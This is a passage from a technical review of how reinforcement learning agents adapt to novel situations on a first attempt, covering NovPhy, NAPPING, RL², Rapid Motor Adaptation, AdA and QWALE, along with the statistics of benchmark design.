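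Each trial has 1 to 40 normal levels followed by 40 novel ones. The main score, asymptotic performance, is the pass rate on the last 20 novel levels, so the first encounter doesn't count towards it. A second score averages all 40 novel levels, which gives the first a weight of 2.5%. An agent that fails the first novel level and passes the other 39 gets 100% on the main score and 97.5% on the second.

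The table gives pass rates at the end of the novel levels for people, for an agent trained with the DQN algorithm and then frozen, and for the same kind of agent with an adaptation method called NAPPING.

| What changes | People | Frozen DQN | DQN with NAPPING |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pig or block has a new colour | 95% | 65% | 79% |
| A fan blows objects to the right | 85% | 6% | 73% |
| An upward air current gets stronger | 78% | 7% | 56% |
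| Round wooden blocks become magnetic | 69% | 10% | 75% |
| The slingshot moves to the right-hand side | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Gravity is inverted | 92% | 0% | 1% |
| The air current pushes down instead of up | 78% | 7% | 45% |
| A storm starts after the first bird dies | 76% | 27% | 21% |

These scores are old and come from small agents trained on a single type of level, but the differences between rows are still useful. The new colour barely affected what the agents needed to do, so for many of them it hardly broke any assumption. Every program failed when the slingshot was moved, even after 40 attempts, while people found this the easiest change. Gamage and colleagues trace this failure, and the one under inverted gravity, to a trajectory planner that the agents used to aim and could not adjust. Since every shot available to the agents was wrong, more practice could not help. Under inverted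 gravity, an agent that chose release points at random passed 3% of levels, more than any other program.

The columns are not quite comparable, because the 47 people played only four novel levels per trial and their figure covers the last two. Their average over all four levels implies that they passed about 65% of the first two and 84% of the last two. So people also did worse at the start, but they weren't experienced players, and some of their improvement may come from learning the game. They also knew that something might change, because they had to report after each level whether they had noticed a novelty.

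NovPhy produces the data needed to study first encounters. Each trial starts with the agent in its original state, so its first novel level is a true first encounter. With 40 trials for each of the 40 combinations, every agent has 1,600 first encounters. Gamage and colleagues plot the pass rate at each position in the trial, but they don't score the first position separately. Such a score would need careful interpretation because an agent can't control a bird in flight, so in a level with one bird the whole first encounter is a single decision. If wood has become magnetic but looks the same, nothing that happens in the level can help the agent correct its shot.

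### How many attempts NAPPING needs

*Rapid Open-World Adaptation by Adaptation Principles Learning* (Xue, Nikonova and colleagues, 2023) introduces NAPPING, a method designed to change a trained agent's behaviour only where it fails. The agent's network already converts each situation into a list of numbers, and NAPPING relies on similar situations having similar lists. After each action, a hand-written function scores the result. In Angry Birds, the function counts the pigs destroyed, and a shot that destroys none is a failure.

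When an action fails, NAPPING marks a region of similar situations. The next time the agent is in that region, it tries something else, ruling out each action that fails until it finds one that works. If this new action later fails elsewhere in the region, NAPPING splits the region in two and assigns each situation to the recorded failure it resembles more. Outside these regions, the agent follows its old policy. This simple form of perseverance needs at least one failure to start and a score that arrives while there is still time to try again.

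In three of the four games that Xue and colleagues used, the experiment's design ruled out adaptation on the first attempt. NAPPING switched on when the average reward over five episodes crossed a threshold, and this check began only after the agent had played five episodes in the changed world, so the old policy handled those episodes alone. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, NAPPING with a PPO agent then restored the median reward to its maximum within ten episodes of the change. Versions of the agent that relied on ordinary online learning or fine-tuning showed no adaptation.

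In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, performance jumped as soon as NAPPING switched on. Xue and colleagues describe this as adaptation within the first novel episode, but it was the agent's sixth. The jump suggests that the method can make useful changes within a single episode when it gets a score after every action. We don't know whether it would have done so in the first episode, because it would have had to detect the change without five episodes of evidence.

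In Angry Birds, the experimenters told the agent when the novelty began. Pass rates fell from just above 90% to below 40%, then recovered to about 80% by the end of 40 novel levels. Performance did not return to its old level when the novelty was a bone that the agent had to destroy along with the pigs. The agent had to discover that the bone was also a target, and finding a better way to hit the pigs did not help with that.

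### What a test of the first encounter needs

The experimenter should not announce the change. An agent that is told when the novelty starts no longer has to suspect that its method is wrong, which is the first thing the delivery robot has to do at the revolving door. Varying the number of normal episodes before the change, as Gamage and colleagues do, stops the agent from predicting when it will come. Some runs should contain no change, to identify agents that abandon a good method as soon as they have bad luck.

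Each agent should get one attempt at each novelty. This is easy in simulation, where the experimenter can restore a saved copy of the agent before presenting the next novelty. The attempt must be long enough for the agent to observe a failure and respond to it, as it is in single-life trials. Experimenters should also record more than pass or fail. For example, they should count a robot that stops with its parcel intact separately from one that wedges itself in the door, because the first has done better.

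Someone has to show that the changed task is solvable, because failure at an impossible task reveals nothing about the agent. Xue and colleagues drew CartPole's physical settings from a range of one tenth to ten times the normal value, and reported medians partly because some of the resulting tasks might be impossible. A recorded solution is only partial proof, because whoever made it may have known about the change. A solution is stronger proof if it comes from someone who didn't know about the change and had the same observations and actions as the agent. By that standard, people's success with the moved slingshot does not show that the task was solvable for programs that had to use a planner that aimed the wrong way.

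A benchmark also needs a matched familiar task. Xue (2024), in *Advancing AI Capabilities for Dynamic Physical Environments*, points out that a failure may mean the agent can't adapt or never had the basic skill, and that a success may be luck. In MountainCar, for example, one agent failed completely in the normal game but solved some of the changed ones, because a stronger engine or weaker gravity had made the hill easier to climb.

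The adaptation gap is an agent's success rate on a familiar task minus its success rate on the same task with a novelty added. If an agent passes 90% of familiar tasks and 40% of changed ones, its gap is 50 percentage points. The two tasks should differ only in the novelty. NovPhy pairs each novel level design with a normal one, but it also rearranges the normal levels to keep them solvable, so part of any gap may come from the layout. The AGNI tests for language-model agents also use pairs.

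### How many novelties are enough

Suppose an agent gets through 60 different first encounters without a failure. Its true failure rate need not be zero. If it fails a share p of such encounters, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

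With n = 60, p is 4.9%, so an agent with a perfect record could still fail in up to about one encounter in twenty. A single failure among the 60 raises this limit to 7.7%. Lowering it to 1% requires a perfect record over 299 encounters, and lowering it to 0.1% requires one over about 3,000.

Small adaptation gaps are also hard to detect. If an agent passes 90% of 60 familiar tasks and 80% of 60 changed ones, the gap is 10 percentage points. Treating the two sets as independent, the margin of error is about 13 points, so the result is compatible with no gap.

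These calculations count different novelties. Repeating one novelty in new layouts adds much less, because an agent that understands inverted gravity in one level will probably understand it in the next. The 1,600 first encounters in NovPhy involve eight novelties, with 200 attempts at each. If results for the same novelty have a correlation of 0.5, the whole set is worth

1,600 / (1 + 199 × 0.5) ≈ 16

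independent attempts. And if an agent handled all eight novelties perfectly in every layout, the formula with n = 8 would still allow 31% of novelties to defeat it. Sixty novelties with one attempt each say far more about the next novelty than eight with 200 each, and they take less than 4% as many attempts.

The limit of 4.9% also assumes that the 60 novelties are a random sample of those the agent will meet later. A designer can draw such a sample from a known list, such as door types, but not from changes nobody has thought of. The limit therefore applies to novelties like those in the test, and how far it applies to others is a matter of judgement.

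### Why a published test stops being novel

Novelty depends on what an agent has trained on, so a test can stop being novel even if it doesn't change. Once developers can download a level with inverted gravity, for example, they can train their next agent on it. That agent may score much higher without being any better at handling unforeseen changes.

Developers can get the same effect without training any weights on the test novelty, because they choose the agent's memory, its available actions and the threshold at which it decides that something is wrong. If they know that the slingshot will move, they can replace the planner before the first trial.

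Even using a test only to pick the best of several versions of an agent makes the winner's score a biased estimate of its success rate. If 20 versions each have a true success rate of 80%, are tested on the same 60 novelties, and make independent errors, the best will score about 90% by luck alone. A developer who publishes only that score will appear to have cut the failure rate from 20% to 10%.

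Keeping a benchmark's novelties secret helps it measure an agent's first attempt, provided that developers also get few submissions and little detail about how their agents failed. Generating new levels helps less. NovPhy comes with 350 levels for each design and a generator that can make any number more, but the generator varies things like the positions of objects, so an agent that has already played one level with inverted gravity isn't encountering it for the first time in the others.

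## Policies that adapt without further training

The *NovGrid* agent that kept trying the old key had no memory of its failures. Memory alone would not have been enough, because a policy also has to learn to use it. Ordinary training often fails to teach this, because an agent that has mastered all its training environments has nothing left to find out in them.

### One policy for a family of environments

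Kirk and colleagues base their account of zero-shot generalisation on the contextual Markov decision process, a family of environments each identified by a context, c. For the delivery robot, the context could include the door's type, weight and handle position. In Procgen, it is the number the software uses to generate a level. The context determines the starting states, the transition function, the rewards and how observations arise from states. The agent may or may not be able to observe the context.

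In this model, the context does not change within an episode, so a door stays the same throughout a delivery. The set of actions is the same in every context, so a robot that can only drive and steer may encounter a door with a knob but will not gain an action for turning it.

A designer chooses some contexts for training and others for testing. The zero-shot generalisation score, J(π), is the expected return of policy π in a context drawn from the test set. The score covers only one episode, so anything the agent learns can raise it only by helping before that episode ends. The generalisation gap is the expected return in the training contexts minus J(π). A small gap can be misleading, because a policy that acts at random will usually do equally badly in both sets.

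The test contexts may come from a different distribution than the training contexts, which allows for novelty. But the definition also requires the contexts to form a set "over which it is possible to have a distribution". This means that someone must be able, at least in principle, to specify the possible contexts, which nobody can do under Knightian uncertainty.

### How limited training hides part of the world

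In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can follow a hand-drawn map, or it can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. During training, the robot learns to read every map perfectly, so following the map is the best policy in every training zoo. But it may misread the map of a new zoo. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, peeking would work better, but nothing in its training favoured peeking.

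The map shows where the otters are, so in the usual sense the robot can observe everything it needs. But its training is compatible with several ways of reading a new map, and it can't tell which is right. Ghosh and colleagues treat this uncertainty as a hidden part of the world. They start with a prior, a probability for each environment that might exist. The training data D raise some of these probabilities and lower others, giving a posterior, P(M | D), for each environment M. At the start of a test episode, an environment is drawn at random from the posterior and stays fixed until the episode ends. The agent isn't told which one it is.

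The result is a partially observed Markov decision process, even if every environment in it is fully observed. Ghosh and colleagues call it the epistemic POMDP because the partial observability comes only from the agent's lack of knowledge. They prove that if the true environment is drawn from the prior, a policy's expected return at test time equals its expected return in this partially observed problem. The policy with the highest expected return in a new environment is therefore the one that best accounts for the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in. Such a policy generally needs memory, because early events in the episode are evidence about the environment.

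Researchers usually recommend exploration methods that accept early losses in return for better performance later. When the score covers a single episode, an agent has less time to make up those losses, so it should explore less and use what it finds sooner.

Standard reinforcement learning looks for the best policy in the training environments, which it treats as fully observed. In a fully observed environment, at least one optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state. In a new environment, such a policy can repeat the same mistake forever.

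Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated this with Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes in ten categories. The agent guesses a picture's category until it is correct or reaches the limit of 20 time steps. It loses one point for each wrong guess. They trained an agent with the DQN algorithm on 10,000 pictures and tested it on new ones. Whenever its first guess was wrong, it made the same guess at every later step. A version that guessed at random after its first mistake did better, and so did one that worked through the categories from most to least likely. All three did equally well on the training pictures, so it was impossible to tell from their training scores that the DQN agent would perseverate.

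### Push, then pull

Suppose that after training, the delivery robot assigns a 70% probability to a new door opening with a push and 30% to it opening with a pull. The two kinds of door look the same. A robot that always pushes gets through 70% of doors on its first try and never gets through the other 30%.

A robot without memory can avoid getting stuck by choosing at random on every try. If it pushes with probability q, it needs 1/q tries on average at a push door and 1/(1 − q) at a pull door. Over all doors, that makes

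expected tries = 0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q)

The average number of tries is smallest when the probabilities of pushing and pulling are proportional to the square roots of 0.7 and 0.3, a rule that Ghosh and colleagues derive for any number of options. The robot should then push about 60% of the time, and it needs 1.92 tries on average, hardly better than the 2 it would need by tossing a coin. After five tries, about 3% of doors are still shut.

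A robot with memory pushes first and, if that fails, pulls. It needs

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3 tries

on average, and never more than two.

Suppose the door slides. The first robot pushes forever, and the second alternates between pushing and pulling forever. The third runs out of options after two tries, but unlike the other two, it has gathered evidence that the door is neither of the kinds it knows. However, its posterior gave the second failure a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule now requires dividing zero by zero and gives no next step. A designer could program the robot to stop and report the problem, but that instruction would have to come from outside the calculation.

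If the robot had known how to slide a door and had given sliding doors a probability of 2%, it would have tried sliding third. With the other 98% split as before, the average over all doors would rise from 1.30 to 1.33 tries, so an agent that can eliminate options can consider an unlikely one without adding much to its average number of tries.

These calculations assume that a failed try wastes time but does no other harm. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy can be the best one in nearly every environment and still do worse than acting at random. For example, a habit that earns 1 per step in 99% of environments and loses 200 per step in the remaining 1% loses 1.01 per step on average. A policy that tosses a coin between the habit and doing nothing loses half as much. In another of their examples, two environments are equally likely, and each of two risky actions earns 1 in one environment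 and loses 2 in the other. Without memory, the best policy is to do nothing, even though that is not the best action in either environment. Similarly, an agent may be right to back away from an unfamiliar door even if backing away is the wrong response to every particular kind of door.

Ghosh and colleagues also built a practical method called LEEP, which trains four policies on different random samples of the training levels and penalises each for departing from a combined policy. The combined policy keeps a substantial chance of taking any action that at least one of the four strongly favours. On new levels of four Procgen games, LEEP beat the standard PPO algorithm in three and matched it in the fourth. When they cut the maze game's training levels from 200 to 50, PPO's performance on new levels fell below that of the random policy it had started with, while LEEP avoided this decline.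 LEEP has no memory, so it resembles the robot that needs 1.92 tries. The result suggests that keeping a substantial chance of taking several actions is useful even for an agent that can't rule any of them out.

### Training a network to use its memory

Hiding the environment during training as well can produce the robot that needs 1.3 tries. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) did this in *RL²* with a recurrent neural network, which passes a list of numbers, called its hidden state, from one time step to the next. They draw an environment at random, let the agent play several episodes in it, and then draw another. At each step, the network receives the new observation, its last action, the reward that followed, and a signal for whether an episode has ended. The hidden state carries over between episodes in the same environment and resets when the environment changes.

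An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward across all the episodes in an environment. The weights change slowly during training and come to encode a way of learning, while the hidden state changes at every step and records what the agent has found out about its current environment. After training, only the hidden state changes.

This scheme gives the agent no separate reward for exploring. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the work that led to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, describes exploration in RL² as implicit, meaning that the agent explores because the sooner it learns how an environment works, the more reward it can collect in the time that remains. The delivery robot could be taught to push and then pull by training it on doors that look alike but open in different ways. No fixed habit would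 work well on all of these doors, so a network that used its memory would get more reward.

Duan and colleagues first tested the method on slot machines whose levers pay out with unknown probabilities. With five levers and ten pulls, the trained network won 6.7 times on average, compared with 5.0 for random pulling and 6.6 for the Gittins index, a classical method designed for such problems. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, the network won 439 times and the Gittins index 464. When they trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, it did as well as the index, so the network could represent the better strategy but reinforcement learning had not produced it.

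In a harder test, the agent had to find a target in a maze that it saw only from the inside. It trained on 1,000 mazes of five by five cells, with two episodes in each, and then faced 1,000 new ones. It found the target in 99.3% of first episodes, taking 52 steps on average when it succeeded. In second episodes it took 39 steps, because it usually remembered where the target was. Duan and colleagues also tried it in mazes of nine by nine cells, with four times as long to search, and it found the target in 97.1% of first episodes. In later episodes it took fewer steps but succeeded slightly less often.

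The 97.1% is the most relevant figure here because it comes from a single attempt in a maze larger than any in training. However, it is from the best of several training runs, and the runs varied greatly. The larger mazes also contained no new kind of feature, such as a door, so an agent that had learned to search corridors without going in circles could do the same in longer ones.

### Half a second of walking

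A legged robot should adapt within its first attempt, because a fall can break it. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) designed a method called Rapid Motor Adaptation to help a four-legged robot walk on ground where it had never practised. The method does all its training in simulation and has two stages.

In the first stage, a base policy learns to walk using 17 numbers that would be unavailable to a real robot, including the friction of the ground, the weight of its load and the strength of each motor. An encoder network compresses these into eight numbers. The base policy uses those eight numbers, the current state of the robot's body and its previous action to choose each new action. The encoder and the policy learn together, so the eight numbers come to represent the features of the environment that should affect how the robot walks.

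In the second stage, another network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of movement. If a leg slips, the difference between the commanded movement and the result carries information about the ground. The simulator can supply the correct eight numbers, so the module learns by comparing its estimates with them. Kumar and colleagues collect the training data while the robot walks using the module's own estimates. These are poor at first, so the module also learns from stumbles, which would be rare in data from good walking alone.

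On the real robot, the module updates its estimate ten times a second and the base policy issues a hundred commands a second, with no parameters changing. In RL², the network learns from reward what to remember, whereas here the designers specify what the module should estimate.

In simulated tests, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of episodes. A policy given the correct eight numbers succeeded in 76.2%, so the half second of movement contained nearly all the useful information. The success rate was 62.4% for a policy trained to cope with all conditions without identifying them, 56.5% when the 17 original numbers were estimated directly, and 52.1% for the base policy without the module. The test conditions went slightly beyond the training conditions, with loads of up to 7 kg instead of 6, for example. They also changed about every 100 steps, compared with every 250 in training, so the robot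 often had to adapt several times in one episode.

The trials on real ground differed more from the simulation, which had no stairs, sinking ground or plants. The robot still got down the stairs on a hiking trail in 70% of trials, crossed piles of cement and pebbles in 80%, and never failed on sand, mud or tall grass. It also carried loads of up to 12 kg, which equals its own weight and is twice the heaviest load in training. Each trial was effectively a first encounter, because the robot's network weights were fixed and its memory lasted half a second. But the samples were small. Most indoor tests had five trials, and even five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

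When Kumar and colleagues switched off the adaptation module and loaded the robot with more than 8 kg, it failed at the task, mostly standing still, but it rarely fell.

This robot walked across a memory foam mattress even though it was trained on hard ground. Kumar and colleagues point out that the eight numbers it estimates need not be true, as long as they lead to the right action. A foot sinking into foam may produce the same estimate as some combination of load, friction and motor strength used in simulation. If so, the robot responds as it would to that familiar condition, and the response is good enough even though the robot hasn't identified the mattress.

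This can work whenever a new cause has familiar effects. It would not get a robot through a revolving door, because no combination of load and friction requires walking around with a moving door panel. A half-second memory is also too short for the robot to try one approach, see it fail and remember not to repeat it. Kumar and colleagues attribute some of the remaining failures to the robot's lack of vision. It cannot detect a drop until it steps over the edge, and by then it may be too late to adapt.

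### Billions of tasks and a longer memory

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, DeepMind, 2023) applied the idea behind RL² on a much larger scale. Its agent, AdA, acts in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world where the layout, the goal and the rules for how objects interact differ from task to task. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. The designers can hide some or all of the rules, and then the agent has to discover them by experiment. It earns reward only while the goal condition is met.

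During training, AdA gets between one and six attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The agent keeps its memory when the world resets between attempts. AdA uses a Transformer for this memory, a type of network that can access particular earlier moments. A plain recurrent network, which has to compress the past into one running summary, could not adapt in the XLand experiments.

The single-agent version of AdA trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks. Most random tasks are too easy or too hard for an agent to learn anything from, so the software kept choosing the tasks on which it estimated AdA could still improve the most. This improved AdA's performance on both its first attempt at a task and its later ones.

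The Adaptive Agents Team then tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks and 30 tasks they wrote by hand, none of which was in the training pool. Given more attempts, AdA scored higher on its last one in over 80% of the generated tasks. On the handwritten tasks, its median score rose with practice about as steeply as that of human players, who were hampered by a lag in their controls.

These gains come on later attempts. When given only one attempt at each task, AdA scored as well as an agent trained only on single attempts. This is evidence that training over several attempts did not teach AdA to waste the first one on exploring, but it also means that learning to improve over several attempts gave AdA no measurable advantage on the first.

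AdA changes its approach within an attempt. In a task called Wrong Pair Disappears, it has to combine two objects, and combining the wrong ones destroys them. With only one or two attempts, it tries different combinations until it finds the solution or reaches a dead end. With eight, it does nearly as well on its last attempt as a copy trained on the test tasks. Much of this improvement depends on the reset between attempts, which restores the destroyed objects.

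### What a meta-trained agent has reason to learn

Lehman and colleagues doubt that such training prepares an agent for the unforeseen. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the agent will operate in the environment it trained in. Meta-learning replaces that environment with a distribution of tasks, but in their view it still assumes a closed world, because a researcher has to specify the distribution and the agent is trained as if its next task will come from it.

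Lehman and colleagues ask what an ideal agent would do after such training. When it meets a task it can't yet identify, it takes whatever actions will identify the task most efficiently. Then it carries out a solution it learned in training, where it met many similar tasks. They call this sketch a caricature, and in practice the agent would mix identifying and solving. But the ideal agent never has to work out a new kind of solution, so the training never rewards the ability to do so.

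The robot that pushes and then pulls fits this description. It already has both solutions, so what looks like learning about the door is only finding out which one applies. At the sliding door, neither solution works, and the robot has nothing left to identify. Rapid Motor Adaptation also fits, because its module only identifies conditions. Kumar and colleagues say one likely reason for its success is that the training conditions should cover what the robot will meet in the real world.

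The argument correctly describes what the training requires, but a trained agent may be able to do more, because no real agent is the ideal one. AdA had 353 million parameters and a pool of 25 billion tasks, or about 70 tasks per parameter. It could not have stored a separate solution to each task, so it must have learned procedures that work for many tasks, such as combining objects to see what happens. Such procedures might also work on tasks outside the distribution.

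Some evidence supports this reply. When the Adaptive Agents Team increased the number of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion, agents of the same size scored higher on tasks they had not seen. The benefit was greater for the larger of two networks and especially clear on the tasks where agents did worst. Training on a wider range of tasks therefore produced more general behaviour. Lehman and colleagues could accept this and still argue that the behaviour was general only within XLand.

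### How far the tests were from the training

The dispute is about what "held out" means. The agent did not train on a held-out task, but it may have trained on thousands that are nearly identical. AdA's 1,000 generated test tasks came from the same distribution as its training tasks. The team wrote the other 30 to require qualitatively different kinds of adaptation, but built them from the same sorts of objects, goals and rules. A new task in XLand is therefore mostly a new combination of familiar parts, which can be difficult but is a different problem from dealing with an unfamiliar part.

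The table shows the test that lay furthest from training for each of the three methods.

| Method | Conditions in training | Most distant test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | Mazes of 5 by 5 cells | Mazes of 9 by 9 cells | Found the target in 97.1% of first episodes |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | Uneven but solid ground, without stairs | Stairs on a hiking trail | Got down in 70% of trials |
| AdA | 25 billion tasks in which tools were extremely rare | A task that requires a tool | Failed, even with repeated attempts |

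The larger maze is new only in size. The stairs are harder to classify. To a person they are a new kind of terrain, but to a robot that cannot see, they may be a series of drops, like those on rough ground but larger. If so, its 70% success rate is an impressive extrapolation from familiar drops to larger ones.

AdA failed a handwritten task called Spacer Tool, in which the agent has to use one object to move another. People could solve it. The Adaptive Agents Team describe this situation as extremely rare in XLand, so it probably came up at least once in training. AdA could carry objects and explore, and the simulation allowed the solution, but the agent did not find it, as Lehman and colleagues would predict.

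However, this is only one task, and the human players had more prior experience to draw on than AdA did. They had been using one object to move another since early childhood, so they may also have been recognizing a familiar kind of problem. The comparison shows that AdA lacked something people have, but not whether that was an ability to invent solutions or a larger stock of known ones.

A more direct test would leave an entire kind of solution out of training, even though the agent could physically carry it out. For example, researchers could train two robots, one with memory and one without, on thousands of doors that need a push or a pull, then give each a single attempt at a sliding door. If the robot with memory opened it more often, it would have learned something beyond telling push doors from pull doors.

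The result of such a test would depend heavily on which actions the robot can take. A robot that can only "push" or "pull" cannot slide a door, however well it has learned to learn. A robot that controls its own motors might accidentally nudge the glass sideways during a failed push and sense the movement, which would give it the evidence it needs within its first attempt. Whether it pushed sideways again would depend on whether its training had ever rewarded following up a result that fitted neither a push door nor a pull door.

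## Learning within a single attempt

A robot whose parameters stay fixed during a delivery can respond to an unfamiliar door only in ways that its training produced. If it kept updating its parameters as it worked, it could in principle finish the delivery using a response it didn't have at the start. But it would have to learn that response without anyone carrying it back to the depot after each failure.

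### One trial and some earlier experience

Chen, Sharma and colleagues named this problem single-life reinforcement learning in *You Only Live Once* (2022). Their example is a disaster-relief robot that has to retrieve an object from a fallen building. It may know the building from before the disaster, but it has one trial and nobody will help if it gets stuck.

The agent starts with prior data, a record of experience in a source environment. It then acts in a target environment that has the same states, actions and reward function but different dynamics or starting states. For the delivery robot, the prior data could be a year of deliveries through hinged doors, and the target environment the building with the revolving door. The trial ends when the agent completes the task. The agent maximises the usual discounted return, which means finishing as early as possible if the only reward comes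 at the end. Chen and colleagues expect success to depend strongly on how similar the two environments are, but find it difficult to state a precise assumption about similarity.

An agent with a single life learns from whatever prior data it happens to have, whereas in meta-reinforcement learning the designer chooses the training tasks. Unlike continual learning, which has no end, a single life is over once the task is done.

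Chen and colleagues describe their problem as a special case of regret minimisation, in which an agent with prior data has a single task to finish in a changed environment. Regret is the reward the best policy would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. Unlike a long-run average, regret counts 500 steps wasted at a door in full, however long the robot works afterwards.

### Why fine-tuning drifts

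The obvious approach is fine-tuning, in which the agent keeps running the algorithm that trained it. Chen and colleagues used soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains one network to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate the return from each action.

The critic learned from the prior data, so its estimates are unreliable in states that the data don't cover. Some will be too high, and the agent will head for those states. In ordinary training, the agent reaches such a state, receives no reward, lowers its estimate, and returns to familiar ground at the next reset. In a single life there is no reset, so the agent remains among unfamiliar states whose values it also misjudges. If reward comes only at the goal, the agent gets no feedback on which way to go. The delivery robot might edge along a glass façade because its critic, which wasn't trained on glass façades, rates each new pane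 as highly as an open doorway.

When Chen and colleagues plotted the paths of fine-tuned agents, they saw this kind of drift. They suggest an agent could keep drifting forever.

### A reward for getting back on track

The proposed remedy is Q-weighted adversarial learning (QWALE), which builds on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). In GAIL, a network called a discriminator learns to distinguish an expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent earns reward when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the expert's. GAIL assumes that the prior data come from an expert, and it gives the beginning of a route as much weight as the end. But in a single life, the prior data may be mediocre, and the agent only needs to reach the end once.

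In QWALE, the discriminator looks at a state s and estimates the probability q(s) that it comes from the prior data rather than from the current trial. During its training, each prior state counts with a weight of

w = exp(Q − b)

where Q is the value that a frozen copy of the original critic gives to that state, on a scale from 0 to 1, and b is the value of the agent's latest state. Prior states that look better than the agent's present position therefore count for more.

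The agent then adds a bonus to its ordinary reward r(s):

r′(s) = r(s) − log(1 − q(s))

SAC uses this new reward to update the policy and a second copy of the critic, and the cycle repeats at every step.

One can work out the bonus for an ideal discriminator. If a state makes up a share p of the prior data and a share c of the current trial, then q = wp / (wp + c), and the bonus is

log(1 + wp/c)

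A state that never appears in the prior data earns no bonus. A state equally common in the prior data and the current attempt earns 0.97 if its value is 0.5 above that of the agent's current state, and 0.47 if it is 0.5 below. The bonus thus leads an agent in unfamiliar states back to familiar ones, especially those with higher value. Staying in one state raises c and shrinks the bonus, which encourages the agent to move on.

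The discriminator takes states as input but not actions, which helps when the dynamics change. In a strong side wind, the agent needs different actions, but the places worth visiting stay the same.

### Results in four domains

Chen and colleagues tested QWALE in four simulated domains, with 10 random seeds each and a limit of 200,000 steps per trial. In the tabletop domain, a gripper has to move a mug from a new starting position to a marked spot. In the point-mass domain, a dot has to travel 100 units to the right while a new wind pushes it upwards and slightly back. In the cheetah domain, a two-legged runner meets ten hurdles that were absent from its training. In the kitchen domain, a robot arm has to close a microwave and a cabinet, although only one of them was open at a time in its prior experience. The tabletop and point-mass domains give a reward only at the goal, while the other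 two reward progress along the way.

The prior data were the last 50,000 steps of ordinary training, which stopped before the agent had mastered the source task.

| Domain | QWALE: successes in 10 trials | QWALE: mean and median steps | Fine-tuning: successes in 10 trials | Fine-tuning: mean and median steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | 9 | 44,400 and 8,900 | 7 | 123,700 and 157,200 |
| Point mass | 8 | 61,000 and 1,700 | 1 | 198,100 and 200,000 |
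| Cheetah | 10 | 74,300 and 68,900 | 5 | 128,900 and 138,200 |
| Kitchen | 8 | 79,900 and 59,300 | 6 | 112,500 and 122,300 |

The means and medians differ because a failed trial counts as 200,000 steps. In the point-mass domain, QWALE's two failures account for 400,000 of the 610,000 steps across all ten trials. Its eight successes averaged about 26,000 steps, so a few of them must also have been slow. The typical run was quick, but an agent with one life gets only one run, which could be slow or fail. In the cheetah domain, where every run succeeded, the mean and median are close.

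With 10 trials, the success rates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 55% to almost 100% after nine successes, and 44% to 97% after eight. After ten successes, the true rate is probably above 69%. If QWALE and fine-tuning were equally good, a difference as large as the one in the point-mass domain would arise by chance about once in 200 comparisons, and one as large as the cheetah's about once in 30. The tabletop and kitchen differences could easily be luck.

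QWALE had the lowest mean number of steps in all four domains. Chen and colleagues write that it also had the lowest median in all four, but the tabletop is an exception. There, a version of GAIL whose discriminator also sees actions had a median of 2,400 steps, compared with QWALE's 8,900, although it succeeded only seven times.

On the tabletop, they also tried MEDAL, a method for learning without resets, and Progressive Networks, a continual learning method. Each succeeded in 3 of 10 trials. Both are designed to produce a policy that can do the task repeatedly, which takes effort that a single success doesn't require.

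### How long one attempt can last

Learning during the trial helped. When Chen and colleagues froze the pretrained policy, it succeeded in 5 of 40 trials across the four domains, compared with 19 for fine-tuning and 35 for QWALE.

But an agent with no earlier experience, which learned from scratch during its one trial, also succeeded in 19 of 40 trials. It did badly with the cheetah and in the kitchen, but in the wind it succeeded eight times and fine-tuning only once, so pretraining hurt there. A trial long enough for an agent to learn a task from scratch is unusually generous for a first attempt. The limit of 200,000 steps is as much practice as *COOM* allows for each task, and would take a robot more than five hours at ten decisions a second.

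QWALE could be much faster than that. In the point-mass domain, the most direct route through the wind takes about 125 steps. The agent collects experience for 1,000 steps before its first update, and half of the runs finished within roughly 700 steps after that. At ten decisions a second, those roughly 1,700 steps would take about three minutes, which would be acceptable for a delivery. The cheetah's median of 68,900 steps would take nearly two hours.

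An agent that learns this way fails many times within one trial, so it has to survive its failures. Chen and colleagues assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, and they modified the cheetah so that it could get up after flipping over. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, tested what happens when this assumption fails. In one task, a simulated arm learned without resets to move an object to a target near the edge of a table. As they moved the target closer to the edge, the share of runs that ended with the object permanently out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. With a shelf below the edge to catch the object, that share stayed at zero.

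### When the way forward is unfamiliar

QWALE also relies on familiar states being good places to return to. Suppose the delivery robot's data contain thousands of moments in front of doors and thousands in the corridors behind them, but none inside a revolving door. The bonus is positive on the pavement outside and zero inside the revolving door, so the robot's first step in lowers its reward, and it learns to back out.

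The corridor beyond has a higher bonus than the pavement, but the robot must go several seconds without a bonus to reach it. It will learn that the crossing is worthwhile only after making it, unless its critic's estimate happens to be right. As the robot waits outside, the pavement becomes common in the current trial and its bonus shrinks. The robot then gives up less by moving to the door, but nothing draws it there. Whether it gets through depends on how much its actions vary at random.

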